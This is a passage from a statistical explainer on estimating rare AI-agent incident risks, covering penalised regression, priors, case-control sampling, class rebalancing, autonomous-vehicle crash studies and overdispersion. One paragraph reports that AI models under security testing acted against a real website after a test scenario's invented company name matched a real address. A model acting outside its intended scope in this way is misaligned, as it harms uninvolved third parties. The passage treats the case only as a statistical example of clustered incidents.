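3. Keep these scores fixed, as if they were an offset, and estimate a new intercept by ordinary maximum likelihood.

The second is Firth-type logistic regression with added covariate (FLAC), which separates the real records from the artificial ones:

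1. Fit the model with Firth's penalty and keep the leverages.
2. Combine the real records with the weighted artificial copies.
3. Add a covariate that equals 0 for real records and 1 for artificial ones.
4. Fit this model by maximum likelihood, and set the added covariate to 0 when making predictions.

The added covariate accounts for the much higher event rate among the artificial records. Both repairs make the predicted total equal the observed total again. The table gives the results for Puhr and colleagues' example and for the agent with no incidents under write access. The agent's risks are per 100,000 tasks.

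| Method | 5 events in 100 people | 1 event in 5 people | Agent without access (4 in 200,000) | Agent with access (0 in 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 5% | 20% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Firth | 5.44% | 25% | 2.25 | 1.0 |
| FLIC | 4.86% | 22.82% | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| FLAC | 5.16% | 16.83% | 1.9 | 0.4 |

FLIC and FLAC both reproduce the agent's total of four incidents, but FLIC's estimate of the risk with write access is twice as high as FLAC's. The record contains no incidents with write access, so it can't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

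### How the methods compare in simulations

Puhr and colleagues compared these methods in 45 scenarios, with 1,000 simulated data sets for each. Every data set had ten covariates and 500 to 3,000 observations, and events made up 1% to 10% of cases. The covariates had no, moderate or strong effects. The expected number of events was always above 20, so even the scenarios with the fewest events had more than the company's record.

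They measured the typical error of individual predictions and the calibration slope. The slope is 1 if the predicted risks are spread out by the right amount, below 1 if they are too extreme, and above 1 if they are too close together. The table gives average results for 3,000 observations with about 30 events, or three events per covariate. It also includes ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero. The figures for overstated risk are for moderate effects.

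| Method | Average risk overstated by | Calibration slope, moderate effects | Calibration slope, strong effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0% | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Firth | 17.9% | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| FLIC | 0% | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| FLAC | 0% | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Ridge | 0% | 1.35 | 1.11 |

A slope of 0.51 is a serious fault. If the model gave a task ten times the average odds of an incident, the true odds would be only about three times the average. Correcting the average prediction does little to fix this, and FLIC's slope is almost the same as maximum likelihood's. FLAC's slope is somewhat better, and Puhr and colleagues slightly prefer FLAC to FLIC because its individual predictions had smaller errors.

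King and Zeng's preferred method did worse than Firth's on the average risk. They argue that a predicted risk should account for uncertainty in the coefficients. If a rare event's score is equally likely to be one point higher or lower than estimated, its risk would be 2.7 or 0.37 times the original estimate, which averages to 1.5 times. So they add a correction that raises the predicted risk when events are rare. In their own simulations, the corrected predictions had smaller errors than those of ordinary logistic regression.

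Puhr and colleagues found that this correction exactly doubled the bias of Firth's method, to as much as 38.8%, and made individual predictions worse in almost every scenario. They caution that how the methods rank depends strongly on the setting. The added bias is a good reason to avoid the correction for anyone who needs correct totals, such as an insurer whose premiums must cover losses.

### Ridge regression and how strongly to shrink

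Ridge regression maximises a different penalised log-likelihood:

ℓ(β) − (c/2) Σ βⱼ²

The number c sets how strongly the method shrinks the coefficients. The sum leaves out the intercept, so the total number of failures predicted still matches the number recorded. In the simulations of Puhr and colleagues, ridge regression had the smallest prediction errors in 44 of the 45 scenarios, but it overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones. That could be dangerous for an operator who blocks tasks above a risk limit, because some of those tasks would appear to be below it.

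Ridge regression's results also varied widely between data sets. In the moderate-effects scenario in the table above, the standard deviation of the calibration slope was 0.81 for ridge regression and 0.17 for maximum likelihood. An analyst has only one data set, and a method that does well on average may still do badly on that one.

Much of the instability comes from using the data to choose c. Analysts often do this by cross-validation, leaving out one observation at a time and testing how well the rest predict it. Šinkovec and colleagues describe an example with 100 people, 20 of whom lacked a certain characteristic. None of the 20 had the event, compared with 9 of the other 80. Cross-validation chose the weakest shrinkage available because each of the 20 appeared to be perfectly predictable, and the resulting coefficient was meaningless. When one of the 20 did have the event, cross-validation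 chose the strongest shrinkage, giving a coefficient of 0.06, compared with 0.55 under Firth's method.

They recommend fixing c in advance, based on what effects are plausible. Ridge regression is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis in which the analyst's belief about each coefficient before seeing the data, called a prior, is a normal distribution centred on zero. If covariates are rescaled to have a standard deviation of one, setting c to 2 means believing with 95% probability that each odds ratio lies between 1/4 and 4. Setting c to 1/2 widens the range to between 1/16 and 16. In the two small data sets, the narrower prior gave coefficients of 1.54 and 0.65, close to Firth's 1.7 and 0.55.

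Puhr and colleagues also applied the methods to 440 heart operations, of which 16 had complications. The estimated odds of complications were higher with conventional surgery than with a newer closure device under every method, but the odds ratio ranged from 3.1 with ridge regression to 5.66 with maximum likelihood. Firth's method overstated the overall complication rate by 15%. If the estimates differ this much, an analyst should report results from several methods.

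### How many incidents a model needs

A common rule requires at least ten events for every coefficient apart from the intercept. With ten incidents, the company could therefore use one covariate. But *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* points out that a covariate with several categories needs several coefficients. If the covariate is software version and there are five versions, the model needs four coefficients for it, and so 40 incidents.

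The rule calls for ten events per variable, but it is easy to count patients or tasks instead. *Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss* planned for ten patients per variable. It had 115 patients but only 18 events for six covariates, or about three events per covariate, and presented the model as exploratory. Counting the company's 250,000 tasks instead of the failures among them would be the same mistake on a much larger scale.

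Even when applied correctly, the rule has weak support. Van Smeden and colleagues reviewed three well-known simulation studies. One supported a minimum of ten events per variable, another found severe problems mainly between two and four, and the third found substantial problems even above ten. Part of the disagreement came from separation, because researchers usually discard separated data sets, which tend to be those with the strongest apparent effects. When van Smeden and colleagues discarded them in one of their own tests, at six and eight events per variable, an upward bias looked like a downward one. They also found that the bias depended on the total sample size and the strength of the effect. They examined the models' coefficients but did not test how well the models predicted.

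*Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2019) replaces the rule with three criteria for prediction models. The coefficients should need shrinking by no more than 10% to suit new data. The model's R², a measure of how much variation it explains, should fall by no more than 0.05 after adjustment for overfitting. The dataset should also be large enough to estimate the overall risk precisely. In one example, a model for blood clots in the veins needed at least 23 events per coefficient.

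A standard approximation for the shrinkage factor in the first criterion is 1 − q/χ², where q is the number of covariates and χ² is twice the gain in log-likelihood from including them. In the company's original record, with 4 and 6 incidents, the counts are 46 times as probable under the regression model that includes write access as under the one that omits it. So χ² is 2 log 46, or 7.7, and the shrinkage factor is 0.87. Raising it to 0.9 would take about 13 incidents in the same proportions, or more if the effect were weaker than the sixfold one in this record.

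Estimating the overall risk precisely takes far more incidents than identifying one important covariate. The 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96/√k of the estimated rate, where k is the number of incidents, so ten incidents give a margin of about 62%. Reducing it to 20% would take about 96 incidents, or 2.4 million tasks at the company's current rate.

### What a record without incidents can show

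When there are no incidents, the number of tasks still sets an upper limit on the risk. If the probability of an incident is p and tasks are independent, the chance of no incidents in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that is reasonably compatible with the record, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n log(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

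p ≈ 3/n

This is called the rule of three. For the 50,000 tasks with write access and no incidents, the upper limit is 3/50,000, or 6 per 100,000. The tasks without write access had a rate of 2 per 100,000, so write access could triple the risk and the company might still have seen no incidents. The company would need three million tasks without an incident to show with the same confidence that the risk is below one in a million.

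This limit is one-sided. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, like those given earlier for the company's rates, would be about 7.4 per 100,000. The one-sided limit also assumes that every incident is recorded. If each incident has only a 50% chance of being recorded, the limit on the true risk doubles to 12 per 100,000.

### What a prior adds

A record without incidents gives only an upper limit on the risk. To estimate the risk itself, an analyst has to add information, usually as a prior. A convenient kind of prior for an incident rate works like an additional record of *a* incidents in *b* tasks. If the company then observes *k* incidents in *m* tasks, its new estimate is (*a* + *k*)/(*b* + *m*). The table applies four priors to the 50,000 tasks without an incident.

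| Prior, as an additional record | Estimate per 100,000 tasks | 95% upper limit per 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Half an incident in no tasks | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| One incident in no tasks | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 incidents in 200,000 tasks | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 6 incidents in 50,000 tasks | 6.0 | 10.5 |

The first prior corresponds to Firth's penalty. The second treats all rates as equally likely beforehand and gives the same upper limit as the rule of three. The third uses the record of the tasks without write access, and the fourth could be the record of an earlier version of the agent. If the company's limit were 5 per 100,000, the agent would pass with the first three estimates and fail with the fourth. Every row uses the same new record and the estimates differ only because of the prior, so a company that reports one of them should also report the prior and explain why it is relevant.

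### When weak priors mislead

When events are rare, a weak prior, meaning one that allows a wide range of values, can influence the estimate more than analysts intend. Kuh and colleagues tested the default prior of a popular statistics package, which is centred on a probability of 50%. In small samples with very rare events, estimates of the risk made with this prior tended to be too high, while maximum likelihood estimates tended to be too low. Neither bias was visible with 4,000 observations and an event rate of 1%.

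A less obvious problem appeared in a study of Covid-19 antibodies in Melbourne. Of 4,799 blood samples, 77 tested positive. The model adjusted for covariates such as postcode, age and sex, and also estimated the test's false positive rate. As the researchers added covariates, the estimated prevalence kept falling, even though the samples were the same.

Kuh and colleagues traced the fall to the priors. Each covariate had its own weak prior, but together these priors increasingly favored a prevalence near the middle of the range. The observed rate of positive tests was far lower. Fitting the model to both partly changed the estimate of the test's accuracy, for which there was little evidence. As a result, more of the positive results were counted as test errors and fewer as real cases. In simulations, the downward trend disappeared when there was enough data on the test's accuracy.

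The accuracy data in Melbourne consisted of 800 samples from before the pandemic, three of which falsely tested positive. At that rate, about 18 of the 77 positives would be false, leaving 59 real cases. If the model's estimate of the false-positive rate doubled, about 36 would be false, leaving 41 real cases.

A company that uses software to search its logs for incidents could have the same problem, but worse. If the software had the same false-positive rate as the Melbourne test, it would raise about 375 false alarms per 100,000 tasks, compared with four real incidents. If that rate were also based on three errors in 800 trials, the 95% interval for the number of false alarms would be about 80 to 1,100. The company could not then estimate its incident rate by subtracting the expected false alarms, and would have to check each alarm.

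## Can uneventful use be sampled, or left out?

A company needs detailed records of only a random sample of its uneventful tasks to estimate how risk varies with conditions. A simple correction then turns the results into absolute risks. Studies that include no uneventful use can show which kinds of incident are unusually common for a system, but not how often incidents happen.

### Keeping every incident and a sample of the rest

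Some covariates take a long time to record. Suppose the company with 250,000 tasks and ten incidents wants to know which tasks involved customers' live data, and someone has to read each log to find out. Reading every log would take more than 20,000 hours at five minutes each.

In a case-control design, the analyst keeps all the incidents (the cases) and a random sample of the tasks without one (the controls). If the company samples 1,000 uneventful tasks, it has 1,010 logs to read, which takes about 84 hours. On average, the sample would look like this:

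| Expected sample | Incidents | Uneventful tasks sampled | Odds in the sample | Odds in the full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without write access | 4 | 800 | 0.005 | 0.00002 |
| With write access | 6 | 200 | 0.03 | 0.00012 |

The odds in the sample are far too high, but the odds ratio is 6 in both columns. If *s* is the share of uneventful tasks that the analyst keeps, then for any group of tasks:

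odds in the sample = incidents / (s × uneventful tasks) = true odds / s

Taking logarithms and putting in the logistic model gives:

log-odds in the sample = β₀ − log s + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ

The extra term, −log s, is the same for every task, so it changes the intercept and leaves the other coefficients (the slopes) alone.

King and Zeng give a correction that works whenever the analyst knows τ, the share of all tasks that end in an incident. If ȳ is the share in the sample, then:

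corrected β₀ = fitted β₀ − log[ ((1 − τ) / τ) × (ȳ / (1 − ȳ)) ]

For the company, the steps are:

1. τ is 10/250,000, so (1 − τ)/τ is 24,999.
2. ȳ is 10/1,010, so ȳ/(1 − ȳ) is 0.01.
3. The correction is log(24,999 × 0.01), or 5.52.
4. The fitted intercept is log 0.005, or −5.30. Subtracting 5.52 gives −10.82, the same as in the full record.

Without the correction, the model would give tasks with write access a 2.9% risk of an incident instead of 0.012%. The company therefore still has to count all its tasks, even if it doesn't keep their logs. If it had really run 500,000 tasks, every corrected risk would be twice the true value.

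### How many uneventful tasks to keep

The standard error of the log odds ratio depends on all four counts in the sample. With the incidents fixed at 4 and 6, and the controls split as expected, it changes as follows:

| Uneventful tasks kept | Standard error of the log odds ratio |
|---|---|
| All 249,990 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.02 |

Discarding 99.6% of the uneventful tasks reduces precision by less than 1%. When controls (cases without an event) are expensive to collect, King and Zeng see little reason to collect more than about two to five for each event. They suggest starting with as many controls as events and adding more until the confidence intervals are narrow enough.

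Very small samples can also cause separation, because with only ten controls there is an 11% chance that none had write access. Uncommon conditions need larger samples, since a condition that applies to 1% of tasks would appear in only about ten of 1,000 controls.

The sample of 1,000 could also show whether live data explains the effect of write access. In the earlier breakdown where it did, about 80 of the sampled tasks would involve live data without write access, and 120 would involve both. With 4 incidents in the first group and 6 in the second, the odds are 0.05 in each, so write access makes no difference among tasks with live data.

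### How a sample can mislead

The correction works only if the analyst chooses the controls at random. King and Zeng give the example of comparing liver-cancer patients at a local hospital with a random selection of Americans without the disease. The patients had all sought medical care and had the right tests, so any characteristic of people who do both would look like a cause of cancer. One solution is to take controls from people who had the same test and were healthy, although the results would then apply only to people who get tested.

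An AI company could easily overestimate the risk of incidents among large customers if it hears about incidents mainly from them, because they have staff to investigate, but samples controls from all customers.

If the company deletes most logs at the end of each day, it may have no log of an incident that a customer reports a month later. It would be safer to keep every log until most harms have had time to come to light, and only then discard a random share.

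### Weighting instead of correcting

Analysts can also weight the records while fitting the model, so that the intercept needs no correction afterwards. Each incident gets a weight of τ/ȳ and each control a weight of (1 − τ)/(1 − ȳ). In the example, these weights are 0.00404 and 1.01. Each control counts 250 times as much as an incident because it represents 250 uneventful tasks.

According to King and Zeng, the intercept correction is slightly more precise if the model has the right form, but weighting can do better if the form is wrong and the sample is large. They prefer weighting in most cases, provided two problems are fixed. The usual corrections for rare-events bias don't work with weights unless they are adapted, and ordinary software prints badly wrong standard errors. For the company's data, software that treated the weights as counts of observations would calculate as if there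 had been 0.04 incidents, and would print a standard error of about 10 instead of 0.65. With only ten incidents, the intercept correction is the simpler choice.

### How rebalancing inflates predicted risks

In machine learning, people often change the mix of events and non-events and don't correct for it afterwards. They do this because a classifier can achieve high accuracy by ignoring the events. One that labelled all of the company's tasks safe would be right 99.996% of the time. Shyalika and colleagues list several ways of changing the mix among the standard remedies for rare events.

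Undersampling discards uneventful cases until the two groups are equal in size, and oversampling duplicates events. Class weights make each event count for more during fitting. The synthetic minority oversampling technique (SMOTE) creates artificial events by pairing a real event with one of the events most similar to it, usually one of the nearest five, and placing a new event at a random point on the line between them.

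Rebalancing the company's data so that incidents make up half of it multiplies the odds of an incident by 24,999. The model then predicts a 33% risk for tasks without write access and a 75% risk for tasks with it. Over the full record, these predictions add up to about 104,000 incidents instead of ten.

With a cut-off of 50%, the rebalanced model flags every task with write access and no others. The original model flags the same tasks with a cut-off of 0.004%, the overall incident rate. Lowering the cut-off therefore has the same effect as rebalancing, and it keeps the predicted risks correct.

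van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured the damage. They simulated 24 scenarios 2,000 times each, fitted logistic models with and without rebalancing, and tested them on 100,000 new cases. Their main measure was the calibration intercept, the amount to add to every predicted log-odds to make the predictions right on average. A negative value means that the predictions were too high. The middle column of the table applies King and Zeng's formula to a sample in which half the cases are events.

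| Share of events before rebalancing | Correction that the formula gives | Median calibration intercept after rebalancing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | 2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | 4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

An intercept of −4.5 means that the predicted odds were about 90 times too high. Without rebalancing, the median intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03. Rebalancing never improved the median discrimination, and undersampling often made it worse.

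Estimating a new intercept on the original data brought the average predicted risk back close to the actual event rate in almost every scenario. The exception was undersampling with 24 covariates and only about 25 events, where separation often left the ordinary logistic model without usable coefficients. A new intercept also can't fix predictions that are too spread out, a common fault after SMOTE and, to a lesser extent, oversampling.

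van den Goorbergh and colleagues didn't test class weights, but the algebra is the same. Multiplying the weight of every event by a constant multiplies the odds by that constant, at least when the model has the right form.

Real medical data show the same shift. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested rebalancing on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients. One of its logistic models predicted coronary artery disease, which 11.1% of patients had. At that rate, King and Zeng's formula gives a correction of 2.08. The model's calibration intercept was 0.05 on the original data and between −2.05 and −2.12 after rebalancing, while discrimination hardly changed.

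Predictions from more flexible models can be harder to correct after resampling. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) examined models that combine many decision trees. In a dataset with 70 non-events for each event, undersampling raised the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies from 0.8 to 39.5 percentage points. A formula that adjusts for the changed share of events corrected the predictions after undersampling but not after SMOTE, because SMOTE's artificial events also change how the covariates are distributed among events.

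Recalibrating the predictions to fit observed outcomes removed the damage in that study. But *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) describes simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which recalibration did not always work. None of the papers in that review that proposed new methods had measured calibration.

A company that needs risk estimates has little reason to rebalance data it already has. Sampling the uneventful tasks makes sense when it saves the work of collecting or reading records.

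### Comparing crashes with other crashes

Some studies include no uneventful use, usually because nobody has published data on it. For *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) collected records of 2,100 accidents of automated or driver-assisted vehicles and 35,113 of human-driven ones. They used the first group as cases and the second as controls, so their model predicts which kind of vehicle had an accident, given that one happened.

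The main analysis left out the driver-assisted vehicles and used 548 accidents of automated vehicles in California. The researchers matched each with five human-driven accidents on the same type of road, at the same place or a similar one within five miles, and controlled for day of the week and time of day. They obtained these results:

| Covariate | Odds ratio, automated against human-driven | 95% interval |
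|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.335 | 0.195 to 0.577 |
| Dawn or dusk | 5.25 | 2.55 to 10.79 |
| Rear-end collision | 0.457 | 0.317 to 0.659 |
| Broadside collision | 0.171 | 0.088 to 0.332 |
| Moderate injury | 0.634 | 0.406 to 0.991 |
| Fatal injury | 0.097 | 0.057 to 0.164 |
| Going straight | 0.299 | 0.178 to 0.504 |
| Running off the road | 0.021 | 0.009 to 0.046 |
| Entering a traffic lane | 0.267 | 0.211 to 0.338 |
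| Turning | 1.988 | 1.421 to 2.781 |
| Reversing | 0.491 | 0.367 to 0.656 |

Abdel-Aty and Ding conclude that automated vehicles are generally safer than human-driven ones in most accident scenarios, but more likely to have an accident at dawn or dusk and when turning. The design can't support either claim. Nine of the eleven odds ratios are below one, but the shares of crash types must add up to 100%, so if some types make up a smaller share of automated vehicles' crashes, others must make up a larger share.

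The result for dawn and dusk also depends heavily on the analysis. In the full data, 3.5% of automated and assisted vehicles' accidents happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% of human-driven vehicles' accidents. The odds ratio of 5.25 appeared only after matching or adjustment. Because the matched accidents happened at similar times of day, differences in how companies and police officers record twilight could strongly affect that ratio.

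### Why a larger share can go with a lower rate

In an invented example that produces an odds ratio close to 5.25, human drivers and an automated fleet each drive 10 million miles in daylight and 1 million at dusk.

| Invented record | Human crashes | Human rate per million miles | Automated crashes | Automated rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 50 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Dusk | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
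| Share at dusk | 17% | | 50% | |

The odds ratio for dusk is (5/5)/(10/50), or 5, and the share of crashes that happen at dusk is three times as high for the automated fleet as for human drivers. But the automated fleet's crash rate at dusk is half the human rate. Its dusk share is higher because its daylight crash rate is an even smaller fraction of the human rate.

Suppose the automated fleet had ten times as many crashes in both conditions. It would then be as dangerous as human drivers in daylight and five times as dangerous at dusk. The share and the odds ratio would stay the same, so the two fleets would look identical in a study that includes only crashes.

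As with the Waymo crashes in the dark, the share also depends on how much of the driving took place in each condition.

Jang's study makes a more limited claim. It compares the mix of crash types in driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with the mix in a national sample of crashes that US police recorded, and it does not estimate how often crashes happen. A language model sorted the driverless crashes by type from the companies' written accounts.

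Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless vehicles than for human drivers. The ratio of the driverless share to the human share ranged from 0.19 to 0.56 across six ways of selecting and weighting the crashes. For crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, the ratio ranged from 0.23 to 0.46 across the same six.

The single-vehicle result is the more reliable of the two. A check against coded fields showed that the language model had labelled too many crashes as single-vehicle, so the true share was probably lower. No coded field identifies turns across another vehicle's path, so Jang used recorded left turns and U-turns as an upper limit. With that limit, the driverless share could have been higher than the human share in some comparisons.

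Other differences depended on how the study selected crashes. Reversing crashes initially seemed to make up a share of crashes 10.3 times as large for driverless vehicles. The driverless vehicles' reversing crashes all dropped out of the sample when a tow counted only if the other vehicle was towed, because all of them had qualified through a tow of the driverless car.

Jang considers the results on turning not directly comparable with those of Abdel-Aty and Ding, though they may seem to conflict. One result covers vehicles that were turning before any kind of crash, while the other covers a specific collision in which either vehicle might have been turning.

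An analyst can turn a share into a rate with one more number:

rate ratio for a crash type = share ratio × overall rate ratio

Teoh and colleagues estimated that driverless Waymo cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. If the same reduction applied to the crashes in Jang's study, the single-vehicle crash rate would be about 6% to 18% of the human rate. With that reduction, a crash type's share of all crashes would have to be more than three times its share among human drivers before its rate per mile exceeded the human rate.

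### Estimating exposure from the crashes themselves

Quasi-induced exposure estimates relative exposure without mileage data. It treats the vehicles that other drivers hit as a random sample of traffic. If a fleet makes up 2% of the cars hit from behind, the analyst assumes it does about 2% of the driving in those conditions, then compares that share with the fleet's share of the cars that hit others.

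Every rear-end crash between two cars has one striking car and one struck car, so the ratio of striking to struck cars is 1 for human drivers as a whole. Counting only crashes above a minimum severity, Jang found a ratio of 0.121 for driverless cars (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), meaning they hit another car from behind about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit.

The estimate that driverless cars strike others at 12% of the human rate assumes that they are hit as often per mile as other cars. If abrupt braking made other drivers hit them twice as often, the true figure would be 24%. Their striking rate would equal that of human drivers only if they were hit about eight times as often as other cars.

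Jang found no sign of this bias, since driverless cars hit from behind were no more likely to be stationary than human-driven ones. This is weak evidence against the bias, because a car that brakes sharply may still be moving when another car hits it.

Counts from Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that the assumption may not hold. In autonomous mode, the vehicles hit others from behind about 19 times and were hit from behind about 161 times, a ratio of 0.12. The two studies use some of the same federal reports, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The ratio was also low when a person was driving the automated vehicle, at about 0.53 (about 48 to 91), so part of the low ratio in autonomous mode may come from where and how companies operate these vehicles. Some drivers may also have taken control just before a crash, which would move that crash from the autonomous count to the human-driven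 one.

The method also depends on correctly recording which car hit which. Coded contact points showed that the driverless car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the language model identified only 7 of them from the companies' accounts, so Jang used the coded fields.

An analyst could apply the same idea to an agent by finding events that interrupt tasks regardless of what the agent does. If outages of outside services interrupted 120 tasks without write access and 30 with it, the company could infer that it ran four times as many tasks without write access. But tasks with write access may depend more on outside services. The company would then overestimate how many of these tasks it ran, and so underestimate the risk of write access.

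## What if failures come in clusters?

Every copy of an AI system runs the same software, so one fault can cause many incidents. A regression model that treats those incidents as independent makes its estimates look more precise than they are. It can also give the wrong probability of a month with few incidents or very many.

The company in the running example counted four incidents in 200,000 tasks without write access and six in 50,000 tasks with it, a sixfold difference in rates. Suppose it now learns that one software fault caused all six incidents with write access, while the other four had separate causes. If the company counts faults instead of incidents, it has four in 200,000 tasks without write access and one in 50,000 with it, so both rates are 2 per 100,000. But the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.1 to 9, so the company can't conclude much either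 way about the effect of write access.

### Where the extra variation comes from

In a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the mean. If a fleet averages nine incidents a month, the standard deviation of its monthly counts should be three. Variation beyond this is called overdispersion.

One cause of overdispersion is a covariate missing from the model. The variance of the counts is then the average expected count plus the variance of the expected counts. For example, if an agent's expected count is 1 incident in an ordinary month and 9 in a month of unusual work, and the two kinds of month are equally common, the mean is 5 but the variance is 5 + 16 = 21. Adding the kind of month to the model would remove the overdispersion.

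Shared faults also raise the variance above the mean because they cause incidents in batches. If every fault causes exactly three incidents, the variance is three times the mean. If batches differ in size, the ratio of variance to mean is the average squared batch size divided by the average batch size, so a few large batches can largely determine it. For example, with nine batches of one incident and one batch of 91, the variance is about 83 times the mean.

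Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reported a case of a shared fault in its August 2026 statement *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Several of its customers had disclosed that models under test acted against a real website. Irregular traced these disclosures to one test scenario, in which an invented company name happened to match a real internet address. It argues that they "are not materially separate incidents". Irregular has an interest in a low count because the scenario was its own, but a statistician would also want to know that the cases had a common cause.

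Incidents can also trigger further incidents, for example when one agent corrupts a file that other agents then use. If each incident triggers *r* more on average, the total number of incidents rises by a factor of 1/(1 − r). Over a long period, the ratio of variance to mean rises to 1/(1 − r)². If *r* is one half, the number of incidents doubles and the ratio of variance to mean rises to four.

All of these causes can produce the same overdispersion, so a company cannot tell by measuring it whether to record another condition, fix a fault or isolate its agents from one another.

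### Measuring overdispersion

The usual measure is the Pearson dispersion statistic:

φ = Σ [ (y − μ)² / μ ] / (n − k)

Here *y* is an observed count, μ is the expected count under the fitted model, *n* is the number of counts and *k* is the number of coefficients. If the Poisson model is right, φ should be close to 1.

Suppose the company's record covers 25 weeks, each with 2,000 tasks that had write access and 8,000 that didn't. Counting incidents separately for the two groups gives 50 weekly counts. All six incidents with access happened in one week, and the other four happened in four different weeks. The model expects 0.24 incidents a week with access and 0.16 without. For each count, we square the difference from the expected count and divide by the expected count. These values add up to 165. Dividing by 48, which is the 50 counts minus the model's two fitted parameters, gives a dispersion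 φ of 3.4.

Quasi-Poisson regression assumes that the variance is φ times the mean, instead of equal to the mean. It leaves the coefficients unchanged and multiplies their standard errors by √φ. In the example, the standard error of the log rate ratio rises from 0.65 to 1.20. The 95% interval for the ratio widens from 1.7–21 to 0.6–63, so the company can no longer rule out that write access makes no difference.

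The correction is uncertain with so few incidents. The week with six incidents contributes 138 of the 165, so without that week the company would have seen no sign of clustering.

An analyst can also miss overdispersion by choosing too small a unit. If the company calculated φ from its 250,000 separate tasks, each with either one incident or none, φ would be almost exactly 1 no matter how the incidents were clustered. The analyst can detect clustering only by adding up the incidents for each period, customer or software version.

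### The negative binomial model

Quasi-Poisson regression adjusts the standard errors, but it does not give the probability of any particular count. The negative binomial model does. It multiplies each expected count by a random factor that follows a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution for positive numbers, with a mean of 1 and a variance of α. The variance of the counts is then:

μ + αμ²

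When α is zero, this is the Poisson model. Otherwise, the probability of no incidents is (1 + αμ)^(−1/α), compared with exp(−μ) in a Poisson model.

The difference matters for the earlier forecast that the next 10,000 tasks with write access would bring 1.2 incidents on average:

| Model for the next 10,000 tasks with access | Expected incidents | At least one | Five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 1.2 | 70% | 0.8% |
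| Negative binomial, α = 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 4.8% |

Five or more incidents are about six times as likely with clustering as without it, so an insurer that charged the right average premium could still hold too little money for a bad period.

The quasi-Poisson and negative binomial models also assume different variances for large customers. Suppose both assume a variance of 4 for a customer with two expected incidents. For a customer with 100 expected incidents, quasi-Poisson regression assumes a variance of 200, and the negative binomial model assumes 5,100. The negative binomial model therefore gives large customers much less weight relative to small ones, and its coefficients can differ from the Poisson coefficients. Ten incidents are too few to show which assumption is better.

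### Why many zeros are not enough to justify a special model

Records of rare incidents consist mostly of zeros, and analysts sometimes respond with a zero-inflated model. This model assumes that a share π of the units can never have an incident, while the rest follow a Poisson distribution:

P(0) = π + (1 − π) exp(−μ)

A hurdle model instead uses one equation for whether a unit has any incidents and another for how many it has if there is at least one. The second equation uses a Poisson or negative binomial distribution that excludes zero. This might suit a service where the first incident leads to an audit that uncovers more, because the factors that cause a first incident may differ from those that determine the total.

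A large number of zeros is no evidence for either model. Suppose the company's 250,000 tasks came from 2,500 customers with 100 tasks each, and ten customers had one incident each. The other 2,490, or 99.6%, had none. With an average of 0.004 incidents per customer, an ordinary Poisson model also predicts 2,490 customers with none.

A record has excess zeros only if it has more than the model predicts. In the weekly record, 45 of the 50 counts are zero, while the Poisson model predicts 41. But a negative binomial model with α set to match the overdispersion predicts 45, so we can explain the extra zeros without assuming that incidents were impossible in some weeks.

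A zero may also mean that the system wasn't used or that nobody reported an incident. In the California tests described below, Cruise had 304 cars, and each was active for about seven of the 24 months on average. Counting every inactive month as a month without an event would add more than 5,000 meaningless zeros. Similarly, a zero-inflated model could treat customers who never report incidents as unable to have any, and estimate their risk as close to zero.

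A zero-inflated model makes sense when there is reason to think some units are immune, for instance because some customers installed the agent without the function that causes the harm. If the company knows which customers these are, it can leave them out of the analysis.

### Did four companies' test cars improve?

Pan and colleagues show how overdispersion can change a conclusion about a real AI system. They estimated trends from 479 disengagements (exits from autonomous mode, not crashes) by cars from Waymo, Zoox, Cruise and Pony AI. The cars drove on public roads in California over two years, with a person in the driver's seat.

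The files come from DR-AIR, a public repository described in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025). The counts follow the state's reporting rules. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) uses "disengagement" for any exit from autonomous mode and notes that certain California rules cover only some safety-relevant disengagements, so figures from the two sources are not interchangeable.

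Pan and colleagues added up each company's disengagements by month and fitted a Poisson model with the logarithm of miles as the offset:

log(expected disengagements) = log(miles) + a + b × month

Each company has its own *a* and *b*. The slope *b* is the monthly change in the logarithm of the rate, so a negative slope means disengagements per mile fell. The last column below is calculated from the published slopes and quasi-Poisson errors.

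| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Slope | φ | Quasi-Poisson standard error | Monthly change in rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 2.03 | 0.016 | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 1.09 | 0.012 | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 2.99 | 0.042 | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 1.12 | 0.023 | −3.6% to +5.5% |

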